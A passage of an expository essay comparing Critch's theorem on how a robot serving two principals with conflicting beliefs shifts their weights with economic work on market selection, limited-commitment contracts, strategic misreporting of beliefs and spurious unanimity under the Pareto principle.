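- The total to be divided always lies between two fixed positive amounts.
- Everyone maximizes expected discounted utility. Extra consumption is always worth something, but less and less, and marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody gives a probability of zero to anything that can happen.

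A competitive market can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation only if it is also *complete*, which means people can trade claims on every possible event.

When observations are independent, with the same true odds each time, each person has a survival index:

index = ln(discount factor) − forecasting error

The forecasting error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the person's forecast from the true odds. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the group vanishes with probability one.

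The proof starts from the marginal-utility condition. Discounting multiplies Alice's side by β_A^t and Bob's by β_B^t after t periods, where β is the discount factor:

u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = (w_B β_B^t P_B) / (w_A β_A^t P_A)

The logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by t, tends to Bob's index minus Alice's. If Alice's index is higher, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so Bob's marginal utility becomes vastly larger than hers. Alice can never consume more than the whole harvest, so her marginal utility can't fall below a certain level. Bob's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption tends to zero.

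This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility functions, but the shape affects how long the process takes. With the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, Alice's weight reaches 1,000 times Bob's after about 84 tosses. If both have logarithmic utility, Bob then gets a tenth of a crate out of 100. If γ is 5 for both, he still gets 20 crates.

When errors are small, even the weights move slowly. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* compares someone who overestimates annual growth by a tenth of its yearly standard deviation with someone who forecasts it correctly. If they start with equal weights, the accurate forecaster has a 76% chance of having the larger weight after 200 years and a 94% chance after 1,000.

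### Patience against accuracy

Because the index combines patience and forecast error, patience can make up for a bad forecast. Suppose Alice and Bob divide the harvest every year, and each year someone tosses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Alice knows the odds, but Bob thinks the coin is fair, which is an error of 0.02 nats per toss.

| | Discount factor | Its logarithm | Forecasting error | Index |
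|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Bob | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

Bob's index is higher by 0.011 nats a year, so Alice's share of the crates shrinks toward zero. With logarithmic utility and equal initial weights, he typically has 1,000 times as many crates as she does after about 630 years. His index would still be higher if he gave heads a probability of 48%, but not if he gave it 47%. If they traded in a market, the price of a claim on heads would settle at Bob's mistaken probability.

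Alice's current weight, however, tends to one, because it depends only on predictions and hers are better. After 630 years it is typically more than 300,000 times Bob's. But it multiplies her utility function, which gives that year's apples almost no value, while Bob's gives them much more. Alice has traded late crates for early ones, so an agent can give nearly all the weight to one principal and nearly all the current benefits to the other.

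Learning speed matters too. Suppose each summer is dry, showery or stormy, and both principals learn the probabilities from experience. Alice knows that showers and storms are equally common, so she has one number to estimate, while Bob has two. Both eventually forecast correctly, but Bob makes larger errors on the way. Blume and Easley's result for Bayesian learners implies that Alice's odds against him grow roughly as the square root of the number of summers. If they are equally patient, Bob's consumption tends to zero.

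If two people tie for the highest index, neither has to vanish. Suppose a coin is fair, Alice gives heads 60%, Bob gives it 40%, and they are equally patient. The log odds of their weights then have no trend, and each person's share swings for ever between almost nothing and almost everything. With more people, someone who ties for the highest index may still vanish. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that this happens when each period has four or more possible outcomes and the beliefs of the others in the tie surround that person's, because at almost any time at least one of the others has had better luck. Even the only person with correct beliefs can vanish this way, if they are slightly less patient than the rest.

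Selection can also discard useful information. Suppose the coin is fair, Alice gives heads 61% and Bob gives it 40%. A simple average would be almost right, but Bob's error is slightly smaller than Alice's, so he ends up with all the weight and the combined forecast moves to 40%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point and studies markets in which some traders adjust their beliefs towards the market's consensus, which can preserve the benefit of averaging. The forecasts of a robot that follows Critch's rule have the same weakness.

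### Where accuracy stops winning

In an incomplete market, an accurate trader may have no way to bet against an inaccurate one. In an example from Blume and Easley, two equally patient people, Alice and Bob, can save only in a single asset, which doubles their money every period. Alice knows this, but Bob expects it to triple. With the utility function in the example, Alice saves a quarter of her wealth each period and Bob saves three eighths, so his wealth grows by half relative to hers every period. Her share of their combined wealth falls from one half at date 1 to 2.5% at date 10. In a more complicated version, Blume and Easley add bets on the return, and Bob's share shrinks toward zero instead.

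This example doesn't contradict the theorem about Pareto-optimal allocations, because the allocation isn't Pareto optimal without those bets. A shared robot would face a similar problem if its instructions could not depend on some of what it observed.

The law can also fail when the total grows. If marginal utility is 1/c^γ and the total grows at a rate g, growth lowers the index by a further γ · g. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally patient, the orchard's yield grows by 2% a year, Alice forecasts perfectly with a γ of 3, and Bob errs by 0.02 nats with a γ of 1. Growth lowers Alice's index by 0.06, while growth and error together lower Bob's by only 0.04. Her share therefore tends to zero, although the number of crates she gets keeps rising. Extra apples in a rich future are worth less to her than to him, so she sells them in advance. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen without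 any uncertainty, so her loss doesn't come from dislike of risk. If Alice and Bob had the same γ, the growth terms would cancel and their long-run shares would again depend on accuracy.

*Market selection in large economies* (2019) shows that even when total consumption is bounded, the shape of utility matters if each trader starts with an infinitesimal share. One trader's consumption can then grow without limit relative to its starting level.

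The third exception arises under *recursive preferences*, which separate how much a person dislikes risk from how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In standard models with discounted expected utility, one number determines both. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that people with less accurate beliefs can then survive, or even take over, for a wide range of plausible parameter values.

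QuantEcon's lecture on his paper gives a numerical example. Economic growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points a year. An optimist overestimates growth by half a point, while the other person forecasts it correctly. The two have identical preferences, with their dislike of uneven consumption fixed at 0.67 on the same scale as risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
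| below 0.39 | either may take everything |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | the accurate person takes everything |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | both survive |
| above 10.7 | the optimist takes everything |

Standard expected utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.67, where the person with more accurate beliefs wins. At higher risk aversion, an optimist who has become poor can recover. He puts more of his wealth into the risky asset, which pays a premium, and he saves more because he expects high returns. These people don't maximize the expected value of a fixed utility function, so Critch's theorem doesn't cover them. The weights that describe their efficient allocations also change with each person's discount rate, which depends on how well that person expects to do.

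Someone who refuses to bet may also survive. Suppose Bob thinks the chance of a dry summer could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and he judges every deal by the worst case in that range. If Alice correctly puts the chance at 70% and offers bets at those odds, Bob turns them all down. If the total harvest is the same whether or not the summer is dry, and each starts with half, he keeps his half forever. Blume and Easley report Scott Condie's finding that such people have no lasting effect on prices when the market includes someone with correct beliefs, like Alice. If the total harvest is risky, their share of it shrinks towards zero.

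### What Critch's version adds

If the robot observes the weather before dividing the crates, Critch's rule reduces to the economists' condition. Critch's setting has a finite horizon, so it doesn't include the long-run theorems, but it covers many problems that the orchard model leaves out.

In the orchard, each person cares only about their own crates, and every crate that Alice gets is one that Bob doesn't, so Bob's consumption approaches zero as his weight does. Critch lets utility depend on the whole history, including things that the principals share, so the worse predictor doesn't necessarily end up with nothing. If Bob loses nearly all his weight in the household, the robot may still repair the roof because Alice also wants a dry bedroom.

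The weather in the economists' orchard model also doesn't depend on how Alice and Bob divide the apples, and everyone sees it. Critch's robot affects what happens next, may see only part of the world, and can choose what to look at. Finally, the orchard model relies on diminishing returns, whereas Critch's proof only needs it to be possible to randomize between policies.

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues said it was new as far as they knew. One knew of no similar work on sequential decisions for people with imperfect beliefs. None of the three reviewers mentioned risk sharing or market selection in their reviews. When Filan asked why nobody had proved the theorem before 2017, Critch guessed that researchers who study sequential decisions and researchers who study disagreement had not combined their subjects.

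Economists knew before Critch that the weights follow the likelihood ratio. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) derived a Pareto-optimal policy for a syndicate that pays dividends over time. He solved a special case in which the group acts like one person whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of its members by explicit formulas. Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem depends on the same weighted sum as Critch's, with each person's expected utility calculated under their own beliefs, and they attribute that step to "standard arguments" in their 2008 survey. Critch was therefore first only in the more general setting, in which an agent acts on a world that it sees only in part.

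## What keeps the agreement honest and in force

Critch and the economists assume that the principals have already signed an agreement and settled on initial weights, that nobody will leave, that everyone has stated their true beliefs, and that the principals have nothing left to learn from one another. Critch listed most of these as problems for later work.

### Choosing the initial weights

Different initial weights lead to different Pareto-optimal policies. In the original cake example, where each principal is 90% confident, the robot does the following.

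| Alice's initial weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Every row is Pareto optimal, including the two in which one person controls everything. Equal weights are not automatically fair either, because their effect depends on the units of utility. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would leave his preferences unchanged, but equal weights would then strongly favour him.

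Outside options limit which policies Alice and Bob will both accept. If each could get 15 without the other, both would accept any of the three middle rows. But if Alice had another offer worth 28 to her and Bob had one worth 20 to him, no row would give both of them enough. They could still agree to a policy that involves chance. If the cake is red, the robot gives it all to Alice. If it is green, the robot gives it all to Bob with probability t and otherwise splits it. Alice then expects 29 − 2t and Bob expects 18 + 9t, so both do better than their other offers if t is between 2/9 and 1/2.

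The initial weights don't determine t. When Alice's weight is exactly 9/11, splitting a green cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, so every t from 0 to 1 satisfies Critch's rule. These policies lie on a flat stretch of the edge of the achievable region. If Alice's weight is slightly higher, the robot always splits a green cake and Bob refuses to sign, while if it is slightly lower, the robot always gives the green cake to Bob and Alice refuses.

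Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point. Alternatively, the principals can write t into the instructions, but then the robot has to remember it. If it looks only at the current weights after seeing green, it finds the two actions equally good and may always split. The agreement would then have been worth only 18 to Bob. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, show that planners who re-solve a problem with tied solutions can break earlier promises in this way. They fix this by storing more than the weights, so that the planner's later choices match the utility it promised each person. It also helps if everyone can see the coin toss. Bloise and Siconolfi (2022), in *A Negishi Approach to Recursive Contracts*, use publicly observable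 random signals where the achievable region would otherwise not be convex.

The principals still have to choose a point. Critch refers to the bargaining theory that John Nash began in 1950. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options, so it doesn't depend on the units of utility. Here it sets t to 13/36, which gives Alice 28.3 and Bob 21.3. People may reject such an offer even though it beats their outside option. A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

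### When the loser would rather leave

After they sign, Alice and Bob will never both want to change the rest of the policy if they learn only what the robot observes. At every history, the robot maximizes the sum of their updated expected utilities, each multiplied by its current weight. It would face the same problem if they had first met at that moment, with their updated beliefs, and had chosen the current weights as their initial weights. So as long as both weights are above zero, the rest of the policy is Pareto optimal, and any change that helps one of them hurts the other. This may fail if Alice reads a forecast in July that the robot never sees, because her beliefs then no longer match the ones in its calculation.

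But Bob can leave without Alice's consent. He expected 27 from the bet on the cake, but once the robot sees red he expects nothing. The losing principal's expectations also collapsed in the FrozenLake runs. Critch and Russell acknowledge that shifting weights will help negotiations only if the principals still honour the contract after their bets are settled. A robot that neither owner can reprogram solves part of the problem, since Bob can't cancel its instructions. But he can stop paying for its repairs, and a nation that is losing influence over a shared AI system can build its own.

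Bob's own beliefs give him some reason to stay. He never expects his weight in the robot's decisions to fall in future, so if he still trusts his model, he thinks his luck will improve. That may keep him in a long agreement, but it won't keep him in if the robot's work is nearly finished.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, asks when two people can insure each other against bad years if nobody can force them to pay. The agreement lasts only if each prefers staying to leaving at every date. In an example from his earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), each year one of the two, with equal odds, receives all the income. Utility is the square root of consumption, and each year counts half as much as the one before. Equal sharing gives each person a utility of 0.71 a year, or a discounted total of 1.41. Someone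 who has just received the income can leave with a utility of 1 this year and an average of 0.5 in every later year, for a discounted total of 1.5, so equal sharing breaks down.

They can still share, but less generously. Suppose whoever receives the income keeps 64% of it. That person gets a utility of 0.8 this year and averages 0.7 in later years, for a total of 1.5, so leaving brings no gain. A planner would choose this division with a weight of 0.57 on whoever has the income and 0.43 on the other. If they were more patient, with each year counting at least 0.59 times as much as the one before, they could share equally.

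*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general rule for changing the weights. If both people would stay under the present weights, the weights don't change. Otherwise, they shift just enough to keep the person who is tempted to leave. When tested on data from three Indian villages, the rule fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income. It did worse at explaining differences between households, because wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted.

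In *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2009), partners who invest together follow a similar rule. A partner's weight rises when they are tempted to leave and remains higher after the temptation passes, so a partner who stays gets more both at the time and in many later periods.

In these models, weight moves towards whoever is tempted to leave, while in Critch's it moves towards whoever predicted better. The two can conflict, because a principal who has predicted badly often has the most to gain by leaving. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines them in a model of two investors with different beliefs. The weights follow the likelihood ratio unless this would push an investor below the lowest weight at which they would stay, in which case that investor gets exactly that lowest weight.

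In the example where the robot can cut the cake anywhere, suppose the principals start with equal weights and are each 90% confident in opposing predictions about the colour. If neither can leave, whoever predicted correctly gets the whole cake. If either can withdraw after seeing the colour and get a slice worth 10 elsewhere, the robot has to give the loser 22% of the cake to keep them from leaving, which means raising their current weight from 0.1 to 0.31. At the start, each principal expects 25.2 from this arrangement, compared with 27 if the winner gets the whole cake and 20 from an even split.

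Over a longer period, the limit lets a worse predictor keep some influence. Suppose again that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and Bob is certain it is fair, and that he would leave if his weight fell below 0.2. A long run of heads lowers his weight to 0.2 but no further, and the next tail raises it to 0.29. Under Critch's rule, the same run could have left him with almost no weight, and one tail would have raised it only slightly. Beker and Espino prove that in their model even an investor whose beliefs are permanently wrong keeps some consumption forever.

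This protection also limits the bets that both principals want to make at the start. Beker and Espino report that for a large class of differing beliefs, no agreement that people are free to leave can be fully Pareto optimal.

These arrangements also depend on a threat that Bob may not believe. If he breaks the agreement and Alice ends all cooperation, she suffers too, and both would gain by starting again. Ligon and colleagues answer that Alice could instead continue cooperating on the efficient terms that are worst for Bob. These are also the best terms she can get, so she would have no reason to renegotiate.

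### Reporting beliefs honestly

The robot needs both priors to calculate the weights, and it may have to ask the principals for them. Another reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues suggested that the rule removes the incentive to cheat, because principals do best to supply a model that explains the observations well. We can test this with a short calculation.

Suppose the robot can divide the cake in any proportion, and each principal's utility is the natural logarithm of their share. As in the orchard, each person's share then equals their current weight. The initial weights are fixed at one half each. Bob reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes that the chance is 90%, but she can report any probability r. Her shares will be

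- after red: r / (r + 0.1)
- after green: (1 − r) / (1.9 − r)

She uses her true belief to judge these shares, so her expected utility is

0.9 ln[r / (r + 0.1)] + 0.1 ln[(1 − r) / (1.9 − r)]

An honest report of 0.9 gives her shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and an expected utility of −0.325. To find her best report, we set the derivative to zero:

0.09 / [r(r + 0.1)] = 0.09 / [(1 − r)(1.9 − r)]

The two denominators must be equal, so r² + 0.1r = r² − 2.9r + 1.9. This simplifies to 3r = 1.9, so r is about 0.63. This is the only maximum, because as r increases, the left side of the original equation falls and the right side rises.

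| Reports | Alice's share if red | Alice's share if green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both honest | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Alice reports 63% for red, Bob is honest | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.256 | −0.507 |
| Alice reports 75% for red, Bob 75% for green | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.398 | −0.398 |

If Alice understates her confidence, she gets slightly less cake in the case she thinks likely and nearly triples her share in the case she thinks unlikely. Bob believes the cake is probably green, and judged by that belief, he loses more than she gains.

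Alice's utility comes only from her own share. Once she is well ahead of Bob, a further rise in the ratio of her weight to his adds very little to that share. The reviewer would be right if she instead wanted to maximize the expected logarithm of this ratio. The ratio is proportional to r after red and to 1 − r after green, so an honest report maximizes its expected logarithm.

Bob can understate his confidence too. If Alice reports 75% for red and Bob reports 75% for green, neither can gain by changing their report. Both do worse than if both had reported honestly, but better than with an even split, which is worth −0.693 to each.

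The original example, in which the robot can split the cake only in half, is even more fragile. If Bob is honest, Alice can raise what she expects from 27 to 29 by reporting 50%. Her weight is then 0.83 after red and 0.36 after green, so she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one. If Bob also reports 50%, the weights never change, so the robot always splits the cake and each expects 20. Neither can then do better by changing their report, so the bet they both wanted is never made.

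Alice has less reason to lie in a large group. If her initial weight is w and everyone else gives red a 10% chance, the same calculation shows that she should report (0.9 + 0.1w) / (1 + w). With 1% of the initial weight she would report 89%, because her report barely changes the total that the robot compares her with. Two nations that share one AI system would have an incentive to misreport much closer to that in the two-person case.

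The theorem assumes that the priors are common knowledge, so Bob would recognize a false report. In practice he might only suspect one, and he would have trouble proving what Alice really believes. Critch expects principals to misstate other things as well. Alice might exaggerate her outside option to get a higher initial weight, or report beliefs that make the robot's decisions seem to matter more to her than they do. Critch leaves the solution to the large literature on designing rules that reward honesty.

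### Evidence that only one principal has

Under Critch's rule, Alice and Bob bet on every difference in their beliefs, even one that exists only because Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. Suppose she learns that he is confident the cake is green because he phoned the bakery, and that the person who answered names the right colour nine times out of ten. Her odds of 9 to 1 on red fall to even odds. She now expects the bet to give her 15, less than the 20 she would get from an even split.

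Bob therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the phone call. Disclosure can even end the cooperation. Critch gave Filan the example of a podcast host who knows that the maker of some recording software doesn't respect privacy, and a guest who agrees to use it without knowing this. The guest might refuse to take part if they knew.

Critch proposes that principals could trade weight for information. Suppose, for example, that the robot must divide its summer hours between Alice's garden and Bob's roof before it sees any weather. Bob's utility is the logarithm of the hours spent on the roof, and Alice's is the logarithm of her harvest. The harvest is proportional to the hours spent on the garden, and doubles if the crop suits the weather. The robot then does best to divide its hours in proportion to their initial weights, which are one half each.

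Alice thinks a dry summer is 80% likely, so without more information she would have the robot plant beans, which suit dry weather. Bob has a forecast that is right nine times out of ten, whatever the weather. If Alice followed it, her chance of having the right crop would rise from 80% to 90%. That increase is worth 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, to her. She would gain from the forecast as long as her weight stayed above 0.467. At a weight of 0.48, she would be better off by 0.028, and Bob would be better off by 0.039 because the robot would spend more time on his roof.

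It is hard to set a price for Bob's forecast because Alice can't fully judge it until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to buy it. If Bob can earn weight by selling forecasts, he may also be tempted to invent one.

Critch suggests a way to share opinions without sharing the evidence behind them. Each principal states in advance what they would believe given each belief the other might end up with, and a procedure looks for a *fixed point*, a pair of beliefs at which neither would move again. Suppose Alice starts at 90% for red, Bob starts at 10%, and each will move one third of the way from their starting belief towards the other's final belief. The only fixed point is 70% for Alice and 30% for Bob. The remaining disagreement is the kind the theorem assumes, and with equal initial weights each expects 21 from the bet on the cake, barely more than from an even split.

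Other answers produce many fixed points, and Critch doesn't say how to choose among them. In the extreme case, Alice and Bob respect each other's judgment so much that each promises to adopt whatever the other believes. Any probability they share, from 0 to 100%, is then a fixed point. If the question is whether the summer will be dry, one fixed point could lead the robot to plant beans and another could lead it to plant a crop for wet weather.

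Critch told Filan that sharing information was "completely missing from the paper". He wanted researchers to design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI systems to inform one another until they all know the same things, perhaps with a small reward for those who knew more at the start.

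## Does agreement based on conflicting beliefs count?

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet on the cake and 20 from an even split, so both choose the bet. But Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red, so by her estimate the bet is worth only 3 to Bob. Compared with an even split, she expects to gain 7 and expects him to lose 17, while he expects the reverse. Each agrees to the bet because they think the other is making a mistake, and since their beliefs conflict, at least one of them must be mistaken.

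According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, by Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, compares two trades to show why the principle is less convincing when beliefs differ. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the opposite preference, so they swap a banana for an apple. In the second, two people each have a dollar. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3, so they bet their dollars on the outcome.

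The same equations describe both trades. But after the swap each person has the fruit they prefer, while after the bet one of them has nothing. At least one of the beliefs about oil must be wrong, which can't happen with tastes in fruit.

### Spurious unanimity

Philippe Mongin (2015) named this problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. Unanimity is *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and methods that the old way of life will disappear. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which would make life easier and leave the traditions intact. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't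 pay for the bridge just because everyone there wants it.

The bet on the cake has the same structure. Alice thinks red is more likely and wants the cake for herself, while Bob thinks green is more likely and wants it for himself. In the mirror image of the bet, Bob gets the cake if it is red and Alice gets it if it is green. Both expect 27 from the bet and 3 from the mirror image. They agree on the bet because they disagree about both the colour and who should have the cake. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of subjective probability, two people with different beliefs and opposite preferences over one pair of outcomes will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many choices.

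Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons to recommend an option, and that a bare preference is not a reason. So the observer must look at why Alice and Bob prefer the bet. Alice prefers it because she thinks the cake is probably red, and Bob because he thinks it probably isn't. An observer who accepts one of these reasons has to reject the other, and is then relying on one person's forecast instead of on their agreement. Their agreement therefore doesn't make the bet good, though the argument doesn't show that the bet is bad.

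People can also be spuriously unanimous about a procedure for making decisions. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who must choose a rule for deciding on an amendment. Some want the amendment and others oppose it, but each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because they expect to win. Critch's principals are in much the same position, since each expects to gain weight.

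Mongin goes further and applies the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people like the first effect and dislike the second, and others the reverse, but everyone cares more about the effect they like, so they all support the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement has no authority either. That seems too strong, because it would also count against many ordinary compromises, in which people accept the same package for different reasons. The narrower objection, which applies only when beliefs conflict, is easier to defend.

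### The duel and a restricted Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the narrower objection with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks he will win with probability p expects a utility of p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, so both men want to fight only if each puts his own chance of winning above 5/6. Their utilities add up to −4 if they fight, whoever wins, and to 0 if they don't. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should be stopped.

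They therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options for which everyone agrees on the odds of each outcome. If all members of a group are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. Assume that the group and all its members maximize expected utility, and that they can divide events as finely as they like. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the group satisfies this condition if and only if

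- its utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions, and
- its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities.

The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition seems to concern only cases where members already agree on the probabilities. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance and two outcomes, x and y, of which the group prefers x. One option gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between these options, so the group must be too. Since the group prefers x to y, it must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues then use a geometric argument to show that the group's probability for any event depends linearly on its members' probabilities.

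For the cake, this supports the robot that averages the two beliefs, adds the utilities and splits the cake. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, which counted against that robot earlier. Under the restricted condition, their preference doesn't count against it because they disagree about who is likely to get the cake. Howard Raiffa reached a similar conclusion about panels of experts in 1968. Every expert may prefer option a to option b even though b is better according to their average probabilities and average utilities, and Raiffa trusted the averages.

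Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin gives an example with an urn that contains mostly black balls. Suppose 1% are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 99%, and someone who drew a white one will answer 1%. If both answer 1%, the average of their answers is also 1%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is certainly even.

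*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection to the restricted condition itself. The condition can force a group to accept a preference that all its members would give up if they pooled their information. Suppose the cake could come from any of three bakeries. Alice has ruled out the first and Bob the third, and each thinks the remaining two are equally likely. Both give the second bakery a 50% chance, so the group must too, even though their combined information shows that the cake comes from there.

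Neither example affects Critch's theorem directly, because his principals have nothing left to learn from each other. In the urn example, Alice and Bob would correct their answers as soon as they heard each other's.

### Two ways to identify a bet

The restricted condition says nothing about most real choices, since people rarely agree on the exact odds. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proposes a less demanding test. One option dominates another if it satisfies two conditions:

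- Everyone affected by the choice prefers it, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief that, if they all held it, would still make all of them prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the shared belief. Suppose an inventor thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning $10 million, but she won't risk the $1 million it needs. An investor who thinks the chance is 30% puts up the money in return for half the profit. They would still make the deal if both believed the chance was 50%, so it passes the test. The deal is attractive because it shares risk, not because they disagree.

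The bet on the cake fails because no shared probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to the split. If that probability is p, Alice expects 30p from the bet and prefers it only if p is above 2/3. Bob expects 30(1 − p) and prefers it only if p is below 1/3.

| Shared probability of red | Alice expects from the bet | Bob expects from the bet | Total from the bet | Total from the split |
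|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 9 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 | 40 |

A smaller bet fails the test too. When the robot can cut the cake anywhere and each principal is 60% confident, the best policy by their own priors gives 65% of the cake to the correct predictor. Because neither principal likes risk, both would prefer this policy under one shared belief only if each expected more than half the cake, which is impossible. By the same argument, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proves that a trade can never pass if it only moves money between people who don't like risk and whose starting amounts don't depend on what happens.

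The test doesn't rank the split above the bet either, because both principals prefer the bet by their own beliefs. Leaving the two unranked may not satisfy someone who thinks the duel is clearly worse than no duel. One advantage of the test is that nobody has to report their beliefs. A mediator who knows the utility functions and sees that both sides are willing can check whether a suitable shared belief exists. One weakness is that the result can depend on which possibilities the mediator lists. Suppose we add the possibility that two cakes arrive by mistake, in which case the betting contract gives each person a whole cake and the other contract still gives each only half. If both were nearly certain of two cakes, both would prefer the betting contract, so that contract now passes the test, even if Alice and Bob actually consider the possibility absurd.

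*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further. It considers a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. She evaluates each option under every weighted average of the people's beliefs, using the same belief for everyone each time. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if it gives higher total welfare under all of these beliefs.

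They illustrate this with a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, who wrote the work on syndicates. Stiglitz thought there was a 90% chance that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson thought the chance was 10%. They bet $100, but they could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner had to pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Whatever the filling was, together they would lose $50.

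In the table above, the split has the higher total under every shared belief, so with equal weights it is belief-neutral superior to the bet. The bet loses 10 units to diminishing returns, which corresponds to the loss of the pillow. If half a cake were worth 15, both totals would be 30 and the criterion would not count against the bet. It would still count against paying anything for the robot's colour sensor, because the sensor, like cutting the pillow open, only settles a bet.

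The result depends partly on the weights. If Alice's utility has more than 17/24 of the total weight, the bet scores higher than the split when the planner uses her belief, so neither option is superior. Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version without fixed weights, in which an option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every one of these shared beliefs, some other option is better for one person and no worse for anyone else. The bet is belief-neutral inefficient. For example, if the shared probability of red is 90%, the robot could ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 70% and otherwise split it. That is worth 27 to Alice and 6 to Bob, while the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob.

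This criterion is openly paternalistic because it ignores what people expect based on their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues limit it to cases with evidence that beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and exclude people who simply start from different priors. Critch's principals simply start from different priors, so a planner would need some other argument that their beliefs are distorted to apply the criterion to them.

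### One belief, one utility function and the Pareto principle

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, discussed earlier, shows that a group cannot have one belief and one utility function, as a single rational person has, and also respect every unanimous preference, unless one member's beliefs always prevail. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a single set of preferences. If the group has to respect only strict preferences that everyone shares, one member must dictate. If it must also side with anyone who has a strict preference while the others are indifferent, no solution exists. Both results assume that the members' beliefs and tastes differ enough from one another.

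The core of the argument needs only choices that matter to one person. Suppose a neighbour offers Alice a pear tree, which makes no difference to Bob. She can have the tree if the cake is red, or she can enter a lottery with a 70% chance of winning it. She thinks red is 90% likely, so she bets on red. Since Bob is indifferent, the group should choose that bet too. If the group gives Alice's utility any weight, it must therefore believe that red is more than 70% likely. If the neighbour varies the lottery's odds, Alice prefers to bet on red whenever the lottery's chance is below 90% and prefers the lottery whenever it is above 90%, so the group's probability for red must be exactly 90%.

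Now suppose the neighbour makes Bob a similar offer, of a ladder if the cake is green. By the same reasoning, if the group gives Bob's utility any weight, its probability for red must be exactly 10%. The probability can't have both values, so the group must ignore one person's utility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) uses choices of this kind to give a short proof of a more general theorem.

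Critch's robot avoids the impossibility because it doesn't keep its beliefs separate from its values. In the mixture problem, the hidden coin determines whose utility function applies, so it affects both how likely an outcome is and how much that outcome is worth. The impossibility theorems exclude this by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. The robot can therefore keep the full Pareto principle and let each principal choose the cake over the lottery. Gilboa and colleagues instead keep one belief and one utility function for the group and restrict the Pareto principle.

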